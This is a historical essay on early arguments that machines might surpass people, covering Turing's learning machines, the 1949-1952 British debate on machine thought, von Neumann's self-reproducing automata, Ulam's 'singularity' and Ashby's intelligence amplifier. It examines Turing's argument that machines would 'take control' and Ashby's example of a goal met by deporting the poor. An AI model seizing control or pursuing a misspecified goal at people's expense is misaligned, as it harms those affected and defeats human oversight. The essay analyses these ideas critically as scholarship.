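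Surprise alone doesn't prove much, because dice also surprise us. Turing admitted that a critic would credit the surprise to the person who feels it, and he relied more on the argument from learning. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, so the teacher cannot have put all its later behaviour there.

The physicist Douglas Hartree, who had helped to introduce computers to British scientists, expressed views on both sides of this argument. In 1950 Turing quoted a passage in which Hartree left open whether a machine could learn and think for itself, and said he thoroughly agreed. But in May 1951 Hartree opened a BBC series on computers, and *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) quotes him as saying that Lovelace's words would still apply even to a machine that plays games: it "can only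 do what we know how to order it to perform". An article by the Turing scholar Bernardo Gonçalves, cited in *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), refers in its title to disputes between the two men from 1946 to 1951. Turing had therefore probably chosen the passage of Hartree that best suited his own view.

Turing had already pointed out in a footnote to the 1950 paper that Lovelace did not write "only". Ten days after Hartree's broadcast, he rejected the stronger version on the air. He agreed that a machine can only do what we order it to do, but said we need not know what our orders will lead to. He compared this to planting a seed, which grows whether or not we understand germination.

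### Educating a child machine

Turing guessed that a machine would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years, without a day off, would produce

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹

digits, provided that they never threw anything away. He wanted something quicker. His proposal was to write a much simpler program that imitates a child's mind and then to educate it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets.

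The simplest teaching uses rewards and punishments. In the 1948 report Turing described a machine with an incomplete table of what to do in each situation. When it reaches a gap, it chooses at random and writes the choice in provisionally. A "pain" signal erases all the provisional entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Working by hand, Turing trained such a machine, with an added memory, into a universal computer, but he was disappointed at how little his method resembled the teaching of a child. In 1950 he added that rewards and punishments carry too little information to be the only method of teaching. A child who learnt a poem that way would be punished many times before knowing it. The teacher would also need a language for giving the machine orders.

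Turing thought nobody could expect to design a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. Turing compared this process with evolution. The child machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

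Here Turing describes a series of machines, each of which can be a better learner than the last. But a person designs every one, as in Butler. The procedure would become an intelligence explosion only if a machine took the experimenter's place.

A few pages earlier, Turing had described a machine that could do part of that job, in answer to the claim that a machine can never be the subject of its own thought. He wrote that a machine might help to make up its own programs or predict the effect of changes in its own structure, and that by observing its own behaviour it could modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. He expected this in the near future. He did not connect it with the search for better child machines, and he hoped only that machines would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

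### Ideas and neutrons

Another comparison in Turing's 1950 paper sounds closer to an explosion. He suggested that a machine might respond to an idea as a piano string responds to a hammer, sounding briefly and then falling silent. Or it might be like an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor, in which a neutron from outside splits an atom and releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The disturbance dies away in a pile below critical size, but above that size it can keep growing until it destroys the pile.

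The difference depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is 0.5, each generation is on average half the size of the last, and the chain dies out. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth generation has about 117 neutrons for every one at the start, and the number is still rising.

Turing thought that most human minds are below the critical size, meaning that an idea presented to them leads on average to less than one idea in reply. In the fairly small proportion of minds above that size, which he called supercritical, one idea may set off a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him definitely below it. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, and left the question open. He admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument and called it a recitation "tending to produce belief".

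In Turing's comparison, ideas multiply within one mind, whose k stays the same. An intelligence explosion would require some of those ideas to be about how to build a mind with a higher k, and that mind would then have to do the same. Turing's supercritical people are theorists, and theorists have existed for thousands of years without any runaway growth in intelligence. He used the pile to answer Lovelace, by suggesting that a machine could give back more than people put into it.

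### How the machines would take control

"Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" is a short talk that Turing gave in about 1951 on *The '51 Society*, a radio discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. He spends most of it arguing against the common claim that you cannot make a machine to think for you. He describes a machine that keeps a record of its conversations and games, indexed in several ways. When it has to make a choice, it looks up similar situations and how its earlier choices turned out. At first it follows a crude rule, such as doing whatever has succeeded most often. Turing expects the machine to investigate this rule later and find a better one.

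He then assumes, for the sake of argument, that such machines are possible, and considers the consequences. Intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thinks they would probably be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying and in keeping their own intelligence up to the machines' standard. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". Together with the earlier part of the talk, the argument runs roughly like this:

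1. People can build machines that learn from experience.
2. As such a machine learns, it can also improve its way of making choices.
3. Machines do not die, so they need not lose what they have learnt.
4. Machines can converse with one another and sharpen their wits.
5. So they will probably overtake us soon after they start to think.
6. So at some stage we should expect them to take control.

Turing's 1948 idea of a "cultural search" strengthens steps 3 and 4. A human scholar spends twenty years learning what others already know, works for a few decades and dies, and his successor has to start from the beginning. A community of machines could share discoveries as people do, without losing its most experienced members.

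But the first four steps show only that the machines could keep learning. Their gains might still shrink and level off below the best human experts, so step 5 doesn't follow. The steps also don't explain why the machines would pass that level quickly. Turing had a possible reason, since he noted in 1950 that some computer parts work about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he used the figure only to show that computers were already fast enough to play the imitation game.

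The last step, from machines being superior to machines ruling, is weaker still. Turing gives no argument for it and only refers his listeners to *Erewhon*. The best chess player in a club does not usually run it, and superior machines might likewise only advise, or not seek to rule anybody.

None of the machines in this talk designs another machine. One does improve its own rule of choice, and a better rule might help it find a still better one, so the talk contains recursive self-improvement in a weak sense. But Turing does not argue that each improvement makes the next one larger or faster. His machines overtake humans through education and long life. Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, reflects this difference. It credits Turing in 1951 with the idea of a potentially rapid passage from machine intelligence to machine takeover, and it credits Good with the intelligence explosion.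 However, Muehlhauser's quotation omits the sentence about death and conversation, which explains how the machines would overtake humans.

### "And then where should we be?"

Turing gave his other talk of 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?", on 15 May, in the series that Hartree had opened. The BBC broadcast it on the Third Programme, its radio service for serious music and talks, and repeated it in July. Jones reports that a typical Third Programme broadcast had an estimated audience of around 90,000.

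Turing argued that because computers are universal, one with enough memory, enough speed and the right program would behave like a brain, provided that what a brain will do can in principle be calculated. He noted the physicist Arthur Eddington's argument that quantum mechanics makes such a calculation impossible even in theory. He also acknowledged that the computer would probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and that nobody knew how to write the program. He compared the task to writing a book about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island without enough paper.

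Near the end he turned to people who oppose thinking machines simply because they dislike the idea. If a machine can think, he said, it might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?" He thus went directly from whether machines can think to whether they will surpass us. He didn't explain how they would do so, and suggested only that if machines can think at all, there is no reason for their intelligence to stop at our level.

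The danger Turing described was mostly humiliation. Even if we kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He said pigs or rats could in theory supersede us too, but we have lived with them for so long without their getting much cleverer that nobody worries about it. He thought the danger from machines was closer, and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which was near enough to cause anxiety.

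A thousand years is consistent with the other talk, where machines soon outstrip us. "Soon" there counts from when machine thinking begins, and Turing gave no date for that. He could have believed that machines would take a long time to start thinking and then outstrip us quickly.

### Was he serious?

Readers disagree about how seriously to take this. Copeland calls the vision of computers taking control hackneyed by now and "comic-strip stuff", but also finds in it a profound grasp of what a universal machine could do, at a time when the only computers were tiny. Muehlhauser takes the prediction at face value and lists it in his timeline next to Good's. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) cites his own earlier article, whose title calls Turing's vision an "intelligent machine utopia" and "irony with a point".

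Turing is often ironic in these texts, usually about intellectuals. In 1947 he describes them talking gibberish to protect their jobs. In 1948 he says they have more to lose than other people, and in 1950 that they are the most likely to need consolation. In 1951 he describes them struggling to follow what the machines are saying. The logician Robin Gandy, a friend of Turing's, remembered him reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle, and described the paper as propaganda.

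Gandy's memory is weaker evidence about the takeover than it may seem, because it concerns the 1950 paper, in which machines do not take control. Gandy also said that Turing was trying to persuade people that computers were capable of intelligent behaviour, which is a serious aim however much he enjoyed himself. Turing could have made fun of professors who feared for their positions and still believed that they were right to be afraid.

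The BBC talk is the best evidence that Turing was serious. He told his listeners that speakers on this subject usually offer comfort by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, but that he could not do so because he believed there were no such limits. He had also returned to the subject over four years in a technical report, lectures and broadcasts. He probably did believe that machines could surpass us. It is much less certain that he expected them to rule, because the sentence about taking control follows from an assumption made for the sake of argument and draws on a satirical novel.

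### What Turing took from the debate, and from Butler

Turing meets the test of contact with the debate on machine thought more easily than anyone, since he was one of its main participants. His 1950 paper consists largely of objections to the idea that machines can think and his replies to them, and he discussed the question with his critics on the BBC in 1952.

It is harder to say whether the takeover idea depended on the philosophical debate. In the takeover passage, Turing starts by assuming that thinking machines are possible, and he spends the rest of the talk defending that assumption. Without that defence, a listener who thought the assumption absurd would have had no reason to consider the consequences. The argument also relies on the learning machine, which Turing used in 1947 and again in 1950 to answer people who said that machines merely follow orders. His remark about machines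 that help to write their own programs was also a reply to an objection.

But the objections prompted Turing to describe such machines more than they helped him work out how to build them. Self-altering instructions came from the stored-program computer, and the training came from schools and the psychology of reward and punishment. A listener who already believed in thinking machines, as Campbell's readers did while reading a story, could follow the takeover argument from step 1 without hearing any reply to Lovelace. So the argument depends on the debate for its credibility with sceptics, and much less for its mechanism. This supports the weak claim, but does little to support the strong claim as it applies to the intelligence explosion, because Turing never put that idea together.

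Turing acknowledged Butler as his source for the takeover. The bibliography of the 1950 paper lists the three chapters of *Erewhon* that contain "The Book of the Machines", misdated 1865, although the text never mentions Butler. In the 1951 talk, Turing names the novel in the same sentence in which the machines take control. He may have had in mind Butler's idea that people lose control by coming to depend on machines. That idea would fill the gap before step 6, and it would work even if the machines had no wish to rule. If he did have it in mind, the most alarming part of his argument did not come from the question of whether machines can think.

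## The British debate on machine thought, 1949 to 1952

If asking whether machines can think leads naturally to the idea of superintelligence, some of Turing's colleagues and critics should have reached it too. They knew the same computers, met him in seminars and radio studios, and heard his replies in person.

### Jefferson's sonnet

Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, gave the Lister Oration, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", at the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949. He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had done so. He thought a machine could easily be made to signal pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, but that no mechanism could feel them.

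Jefferson asked what causes the poem and whether its author is aware of it. His test did not depend on the poem's quality, so a machine could write better sonnets than Shakespeare and still fail. Anyone who judges machines this way has little reason to wonder how far their abilities might exceed ours.

Turing replied in the press that he did not think one could draw the line even at sonnets. Gonçalves quotes him as adding that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. Turing also told *The Times* that the Manchester researchers would try to find out how far the machine could think for itself. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, this was not the laboratory's official purpose, and neither Max Newman, who had started the computer project, nor its engineer Freddie Williams would have said anything like it.

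In a 1960 postscript, quoted in Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, Jefferson called the oration "a protest against jumping to conclusions". He remembered Turing as believing passionately that computers had all but solved the problem of mind and brain. He does not mention machines overtaking people in that passage.

### Polanyi's argument from Gödel

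In October 1949 Dorothy Emmet, Manchester's professor of philosophy, organised a seminar to discuss Turing's claims. According to *Manchester minds and MIT ones*, the participants made little progress. One participant, Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to social studies and philosophy, prepared a statement arguing that no machine can represent the mind. Blum (2010) published the statement in *Michael Polanyi*, along with the minutes of the discussion.

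Polanyi assumed that a computing machine can do exactly what a formal system can do, which is to handle symbols by fixed rules. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a formula that can be neither proved nor disproved within it. Polanyi argued that a person who follows the proof can see that this formula is true and add it to the axioms. The enlarged system has an undecided formula of its own, so the person can repeat the step without end. Polanyi thought no set of rules could capture this process and only a mind could carry it out.

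Polanyi also had a looser argument, taken from Kant. Somebody has to decide when a rule applies, and if we write a second rule to settle that, somebody has to decide when the second rule applies. His example was the attempts in France and Switzerland to bind judges to the letter of the law, which failed because the judges still had to interpret it. Kant had called judgment a talent that nobody can teach, and Polanyi concluded that nobody could build it into a machine either.

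Newman answered the first argument by saying that Gödel's undecided formulas come from a definite rule, so a machine can produce them too. He thought it more interesting to ask whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper, which seemed to require new ideas. Blum also found handwritten comments on Polanyi's statement and thinks Turing may have written them. Polanyi had written that our minds do not share the limits of formal languages, and the comment on this is "But they are", meaning that our minds are limited in the same way. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas revived the argument from Gödel in 1961.

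Polanyi had described something like recursive self-improvement, in which a thinker reflects on his own rules, arrives at a stronger set, and then reflects on those. He held that only people could do this, but if Newman was right, a machine could do it too. Neither man is on record as pointing out that such a machine would be improving itself. The machine would not have become much cleverer, though, because adding Gödel's formulas one at a time settles few of the questions people want answered.

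The minutes are a rough draft by a member of the philosophy department. Copeland also edited them, as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, under the names of Turing and others. According to the minutes, Polanyi insisted that one can fully specify a machine but not a mind. Turing replied that the fact that nobody had yet specified the mind did not prove that nobody could. He pointed out that nobody could work out from outside what program somebody had put into even quite a simple machine. Emmet thought the vital difference was that a machine is not conscious. Jefferson and the zoologist J. Z. Young spent much of the meeting disagreeing about electrical recordings of the brain.

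Nobody in the minutes mentions machines more intelligent than people, not even Turing, who had written about such machines the year before, though the minute-taker may have missed a remark. Gonçalves argues that the seminar discussions, and the offprint of his oration that Jefferson gave Turing afterwards, led Turing to write the 1950 paper and propose the imitation game, which tests whether a machine can pass as a person.

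### What Hartree thought computers could do

Douglas Hartree was professor of mathematical physics at Cambridge and had used ENIAC in America. His book *Calculating Instruments and Machines* came out in June 1949, and Gonçalves believes it made Hartree the first twentieth-century computer pioneer to acknowledge Ada Lovelace's work. I. J. Good made his first remark about machines surpassing people in a review of the book.

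In the passage of his book that Turing quoted in 1950, Hartree left open whether a machine might one day think for itself, but he did not think the machines built or planned at the time could.

In his BBC talk of May 1951, Hartree explained why even a program that changes its own instructions was not an exception. Jones quotes him as saying that such a program can choose between procedures much as a human clerk would with pencil and paper. But the programmer has to work out every change and every criterion for making it, and the machine then carries out these instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". Hartree granted that playing chess would come very near what people ordinarily call thinking, but he still applied Lovelace's words to it, since someone would have to program the game.

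Hartree's rule allows a machine to be much faster than its makers. It may also allow a machine to know more than they do, depending on what counts as knowing how to order something. On the radio in 1952, Newman described a computer that has to find the move that forces checkmate in two. It picks a move at random and checks all the consequences. If the move fails, the machine stops, and the operator can start it again. If the move works, the machine prints it and replaces the instruction "choose at random" with an instruction to try that move. From then on it gives the right answer immediately, although the programmer never knew the answer.

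The programmer knew how to order a search and recognise success, so Hartree could accept Newman's program and keep his rule. The rule excludes a machine that succeeds by a method nobody knew how to give it. Someone who wanted a computer to design better computers would therefore have to supply a practical way of searching through designs and a test for which are better. Nobody in 1951 could write such a program, but it does not follow from Hartree's rule that nobody ever could.

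### The other BBC talks

Newman gave the second talk in the series. He warned listeners against imagining that the machine understands its orders, and said that it obeys them as a train obeys the points, going to Crewe or Macclesfield depending on how they are set. But he said that even a program of moderate length can be so complex that its author can't predict what it will do. He therefore thought that Lovelace's statement "needs to be received with some reserve". He didn't take the argument further, because he thought the end of a talk was the wrong place for such a controversial subject.

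Williams talked almost entirely about how to store half a million digits where the machine could reach them within about a thousandth of a second. Maurice Wilkes, who had designed the EDSAC computer at Cambridge, talked mostly about its work for astronomers, economists and other scientists. But he mentioned that some programming tasks that seem to need human intelligence can be done by rules. Turing had made the same observation in 1947 and gone on to joke about programmers losing their jobs. Wilkes was concerned with mistakes, such as forgetting to clear a register before adding up a column of numbers. The EDSAC had 3,000 valves and in its early days usually ran for only minutes before something failed, so reliability was a more urgent concern for Wilkes than being overtaken by the machine.

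Jones prints only extracts from the talks, so he may have left out a passing remark about superior machines. But he reports that the speakers other than Turing repeatedly assured the public that their work was not leading to "electronic brains".

Jones found one review of Turing's talk, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's magazine *The Listener*. Armstrong discussed Turing's question about where we should be if machines could think. He wrote that he also disliked the idea but wasn't frightened by it. He thought it rested on a misuse of words, because calling a machine a thinker defines thought as a mechanical process. Turing had begun his 1950 paper by refusing to decide whether machines can think from how people commonly use "machine" and "think", which he said would call for a Gallup poll. Armstrong responded to the warning about more intelligent machines by returning to the question of whether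 machines think at all.

### Wilkes accepts most of Turing's premises

Wilkes explained the question of machine thought to readers of the *Spectator*, a weekly magazine, in *Can Machines Think?* (August 1951). He replaced the question with Turing's imitation game and said that no existing machine was in the least capable of passing it.

Wilkes then described a program that converts pence into pounds and shillings and alters one of its own instructions as it runs. He wrote that if the program can change one operation, it can change others, until little or nothing of the original is left.

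His next example is a machine that appears to learn. It decodes Morse by comparing each signal with a list of letters. It counts how often each letter occurs and moves the common ones to the top of the list, so it gets faster. Given a message in another language, it slows down at first and then speeds up again. But changing the language with every sentence would defeat the machine, unless the programmer had anticipated this.

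Wilkes thought the hard problem was writing a general program that could learn any subject. An operator would approve or disapprove of each answer, and the machine would keep changing its program to maximize approval. He knew of no detailed proposal for such a program, and thought it a matter of opinion whether anyone would ever write one. He thought it would need a bigger and perhaps faster machine, but not a more complicated one. He also warned against arguing that a machine can't think because it lacks consciousness. He wrote that such arguments lead too quickly to solipsism, the view that one's own mind is the only one that exists.

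Wilkes's position was very close to Turing's. He judged machines by their answers, expected learning to require self-modifying programs, and distrusted objections like Jefferson's. But he asked only how far machines could "simulate human behaviour", not what would happen if the general learning program worked and somebody went on teaching it.

### The 1952 broadcast

In January 1952 the BBC recorded Turing, Newman and Jefferson discussing whether calculating machines can think. The Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite chaired the discussion. Turing described the imitation game again, this time with a jury, and said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance in the game with no questions barred.

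Braithwaite's main contribution was about motives. He said that people learn from what they attend to, and that they attend to what interests them, which depends largely on their appetites. A machine that solves only the problems people set it would not learn as we do, so its makers might have to give it something like appetites, and perhaps emotions too. He did not consider that such a machine might satisfy its appetites at our expense, a possibility that would have given Turing a reason for his claim that machines would take control.

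Turing admitted that in his own experiments the machine had learnt very slowly and needed a great deal of teaching. He hoped for "a sort of snowball effect". The more a machine had learnt, the easier the next thing should be to learn, because in learning any subject it would probably also learn how to learn. This is close to the step missing from his 1951 talk, since here Turing says that one improvement should speed up the next.

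How far this snowball effect goes depends on what limits the speed of learning. Suppose a machine takes ten weeks to learn its first subject and a tenth less time for each one after that. It would then learn any number of subjects in under a hundred weeks. But if every subject takes at least a week, the machine will eventually learn only one a week. Turing did not say which he expected. He noted that the same effect occurs in an intelligent human mind, and human learning does not speed up indefinitely. He also presented the effect as a way to save teachers trouble, and did not connect it with machines surpassing people. When he asked Braithwaite for his view of learning, Braithwaite talked about appetites instead.

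Newman came nearest to describing a machine that could outdo people. He said everyone would agree that a machine had begun to think if it could solve mathematical problems with no known method of solution, by making a mathematician's sudden "pounce on an idea". Unlike the imitation game, this test can show ability above the human level, because a machine could pass it by solving a problem that had defeated every mathematician. He also compared a computer's work to the mosaics at Ravenna, which are only little coloured stones when seen through binoculars, and said there was no obvious limit to the patterns of thought a machine could imitate.

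But Newman complained that too much of the argument was about hypothetical machines. He said he could take an hour or two to write a program that analysed the whole of chess, but it would take thousands of millions of years to run. He thought engineers would probably never make computers more than a thousand or two times faster, and called it science fiction to assume that computers would one day finish such runs in a flash. Even at two thousand times the speed, a run of a thousand million years would take half a million years. Engineers have since exceeded his figure enormously, though he was right that speed alone would not make that program practical. Turing answered that brains manage to think in a reasonable time, so the problem might be smaller than it looked. That is a good reason to expect machines as clever as people, but not cleverer ones.

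The participants discussed how large a machine would have to be to match a brain, but nobody asked what a machine twice that size would be like. Jefferson put the number of nerve cells in the brain at ten thousand million or more. Turing equated the half-million digits in the Manchester computer with half a million cells, so it would take at least 20,000 such machines to match a brain. Jefferson doubted that size was the whole difference, but Turing insisted that size was what mattered.

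Jefferson had changed his position somewhat since his oration. He now accepted that one might have to call the result of a machine's work thought, and he said machines could do things that would take a person thousands of lives. "But that old slow coach, man, is the one with the ideas", he added. He ended the programme by imagining two machines discussing why human beings think that they think. According to notes from a lecture he gave that February, which Blum also prints, he conceded that machines think "of a sort" and are good at arithmetic, but maintained that they cannot produce anything new.

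### What Turing held that the others did not

All these people pass the test of contact, since they took part in the debate on machine thought. The dependence test cannot be applied to them, because none of them is known to have argued that machines would surpass us in general intelligence. Their other sources differed from Turing's. Polanyi drew on logic and Kant, Jefferson on physiology, and Hartree, Newman and Wilkes on their experience of computers. None of them cited Butler in these discussions.

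Polanyi and Jefferson had an obvious reason not to expect superintelligence, because each believed machines would always lack something that humans have. Newman and Wilkes had no such reason. They took machine learning seriously and left the future of machine thought open, but they still treated the human mind as the level for machines to match. Turing believed machines could match every human intellectual ability, and he saw nothing about the human level that would make them stop there.

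The other participants may have thought of the idea without mentioning it. Scientists who were tired of headlines about electronic brains had good reason not to prompt another, and Newman plainly thought speculation about distant machines was a waste of the discussion. Their silence is therefore better evidence of what the debate encouraged people to say than of what they believed.

The dates are firmer evidence that Turing did not get the idea from Jefferson's oration, the seminar or the broadcasts. He had already talked about machines replacing their programmers in 1947 and about rivals in intellectual power in 1948. He may still have needed earlier arguments about machine minds. Newman and Wilkes did not mention the idea, but this is evidence only against debate about machine minds being enough to produce it. Such debate could still have been necessary.

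## Self-reproducing and self-improving machines, from von Neumann to Minsky

While British scientists argued about whether machines could think, John von Neumann was asking how anything can produce something as complicated as itself. Living things do this, but no machine had. He discussed the problem at a symposium on the brain in Pasadena in September 1948, and at greater length in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, the year before Turing's paper on the imitation game came out.

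### A machine that builds its own copy

Von Neumann began his Pasadena lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, with a contradiction. A machine that makes another machine must somehow contain a complete description of it and the equipment to carry that description out. The product should therefore be simpler than its maker, just as the parts a machine tool cuts are simpler than the tool. But organisms reproduce without getting simpler, and some of their descendants have become more complicated through evolution.

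To resolve this, he imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts. In his Illinois lectures, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann called for about a dozen kinds of part. Burks also reconstructed a list of eight kinds from the accounts of people who had heard von Neumann talk in Princeton in June 1948. Four of the eight handle signals, and the others are a girder, a muscle, a part that welds and a part that cuts. The machine catches any part that drifts against it and tests it to identify its kind. A part that contracts when stimulated, for example, is a muscle.

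The machine carries a coded description in the form of a chain of girders, on which a side piece stands for 1 and a missing side piece for 0. Its constructor, A, can read the description of any machine and build that machine from the floating parts. Its copier, B, duplicates any description. Its controller, C, switches A and B on and off.

Suppose the machine holds a description of some other machine, X. In the Illinois version, C first tells B to copy the description. Then it tells A to build X, which uses up one of the copies. Finally, C fastens a remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose. X could be anything, so nothing has reproduced yet. But if φ stands for "the description of", and X is the machine A + B + C itself, then

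(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

and the offspring can do the same again. Von Neumann pointed out that this is not circular, because he had specified A, B and C so that they work for any X before he chose this one.

The machine has to both follow its description and copy it. The description lists the parts of A, B and C, but it doesn't list itself. If the machine only followed it, the offspring would have a constructor, a copier and a controller but no description, so it could not build anything. Adding a description of the description would not help, because the longer description would need describing too, without end. Copying avoids this regress. B can copy the description without interpreting it, just as a person can copy out a page in a language he cannot read. But if the machine only copied the description, it would produce more descriptions and no machines.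 *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, calls this double use the fundamental feature of the design. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene in 1948, five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA.

The comparison also works for mutations. Suppose the description includes another machine, D, which does some other job. A random change to the description of A, B or C will usually make the offspring sterile, but one to the description of D gives the offspring a slightly different D, which it passes on.

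### What becomes explosive above the critical size

Von Neumann concluded in 1948 that when machines build other machines, complexity declines from one to the next only below a certain level. Above that level, complexity can be "self-supporting and even increasing". In the Illinois lectures he called this level a critical size and guessed that it lay in the millions of parts. Above it, he said, this process "can become explosive", with each machine producing others that are more complex and have "higher potentialities" than itself.

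This looks very much like an intelligence explosion, particularly because of what von Neumann meant by complexity. He meant how difficult and involved a machine's operations are, not how intricate the machine is, so a more complex machine is a more capable one. Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, says that von Neumann came very close to the idea in 1949, and a reader commented below it that von Neumann may have been the first to talk explicitly about machines creating machines more intelligent than themselves. But Campbell had published a story about that in 1932, and von Neumann did not mention intelligence in either passage.

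His construction also shows less than his conclusion suggests. A machine without D can produce a machine with D if it carries a description that includes D. But von Neumann said that a description is, on any reasonable view, as complex as the thing it describes, so the parent already had the extra complexity in coded form. To go further, the machine needs a new description, and it does not work out a better design itself. Either a person writes the new description, as in Butler, or a random change produces it.

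Von Neumann knew that he had not settled whether machines that build machines can progress to more complicated and more efficient types. This was the last of five questions about automata that he listed in a manuscript he began in 1952. He expected to give definite answers to the questions about construction and self-reproduction, but he wrote that this one needed a clearer definition of efficiency.

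We can't infer speed from the word "explosive", since a process can yield a more complex machine in every generation and still take a million years. And von Neumann may not have used the word at all. Burks worked from a typescript with gaps and unintelligible passages, and he warned readers that he had edited the text heavily. The recording no longer exists. If von Neumann used the word, he may have been thinking of the atomic bomb, which he had helped to design. A year after the lectures, Turing compared ideas in a mind to an atomic pile, and Good later wrote of a critical size. But Good can't have got the word from the printed lectures, which came out in 1966, after his own papers on the subject.

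Nils Barricelli, a visitor to von Neumann's group in Princeton, began evolving numbers on its computer in 1953. Each number could copy itself into nearby squares with the help of other numbers, and groups formed that reproduced, mutated and competed. *From Idea to Reality* describes later experiments in which he made rival groups play a simple game for each disputed square. Their play improved in several runs in 1960, but the results varied, and in at least one run a parasite evolved that disrupted its host's progress. Barricelli had shown that random change and selection could improve a program, but his experiments produced nothing like an intelligence explosion.

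### McCulloch's machines that learn

Warren McCulloch, an American neurophysiologist, had heard von Neumann speak in Pasadena. He retold the idea in 1952, with the same threshold and the same constructor and copier, and added that because such a machine can learn, "it could make other machines better adapted to its environment".

This removes the need to wait for lucky accidents. Suppose a machine detects that one of its joints keeps breaking in the cold. If it can write a stronger joint into the description it passes on, its offspring will be built with that joint. McCulloch does not explain in the passage how the machine would do this. Von Neumann's copier duplicates the description unchanged, so the machine would need another component to determine which part to change, and how.

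Even with that component, the offspring might only be tougher. An explosion requires each machine to be better than the last at improving machines, and stronger joints don't help with that. McCulloch came close to this idea, since a machine might also learn how to learn or how to design, but he doesn't make that point in the passage.

### The singularity that Ulam reported

Von Neumann is also credited with originating the idea of the technological singularity. The credit rests on a sentence about an "essential singularity" in Ulam's obituary of him, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). The sentence mentions accelerating technology and "changes in the mode of human life", and describes the singularity as a point after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

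The sentence comes in a passage about von Neumann's conversation and character, directly after his remark that people might one day lose interest in science. It doesn't mention computers, automata or intelligence. Ulam discusses the theory of automata thirty pages later and doesn't connect the two subjects.

"Singularity" may not even have been von Neumann's word. Ulam puts the remark about science in quotation marks, but he only paraphrases this conversation and does not date it. Letters between the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that Ulam did not revise the sentence much. It already had the same wording in the draft he sent Oppenheimer in December 1957. Ulam called the draft hasty and asked what to omit or add, and Oppenheimer answered that he would not change a word.

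Von Neumann himself wrote about the dangers of technology in *Can We Survive Technology*, a 1955 essay in Fortune. He described a crisis that had arisen because the world had become too small and too poorly organised for its technology. This fits the conversation that Ulam reported and has nothing to do with machines that outthink people. Vernor Vinge later used "singularity" to mean the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and many readers have since read that meaning back into Ulam's sentence.

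### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, wanted machines to solve problems that no human mind could. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) observed that hardly anyone has an IQ above 150 and that nobody tested had reached 200. He compared looking for a genius to run the economy with the Romans' hope of breeding stronger slaves. The steam engine later solved the Romans' problem by letting one workman control a thousand horsepower.

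Ashby refused to ask what intelligence "really" is. He wrote that we have problems and want answers, and he treated finding an answer as selecting it from all the possible ones. He argued that producing the possibilities is easy. His example was a trigonometric equation of thirteen symbols, each of which could be any of fifty, so there are 50¹³ possible strings. He calculated that if we read the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air as a code, they spell out the correct equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also spell out every wrong string, and nothing in the air separates the correct equation from the others.

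Ashby then considered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. He answered with the example of a stoker in a factory. A medieval engineer would have said, correctly, that no machine gives out more work than a man puts in. But the stoker only shovels coal, and the coal turns the wheels. Energy is conserved at both stages, yet the stoker controls far more power than his muscles produce.

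Selection can also work in two stages, with a small selection bringing about a much larger one. A man who knows two plumbers decides to ring Green and not Brown, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

Ashby had built a machine that worked this way, the homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle, and it kept changing its own settings until all four needles were stable in the centre. The settings came from about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. He specified the result he wanted but did not know which combination would produce it.

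This is a better answer to Hartree than Turing's remark that machines surprised him, because it explains how a machine can find something its designer didn't know. But the machine still has to search, and at a million random tries a second it would need almost 400 million years on average to find Ashby's equation. If it could check each symbol separately, it would need about fifty tries for each, or 650 altogether. An amplifier is therefore useful only if the problem allows partial successes or some other shortcut. Ashby went on to discuss ways of reducing the search, and this is still a large part of work on AI.

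The designer also has to specify what counts as success. Ashby imagined using an amplifier to find a stable society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. A country could meet all three conditions by deporting its poor.

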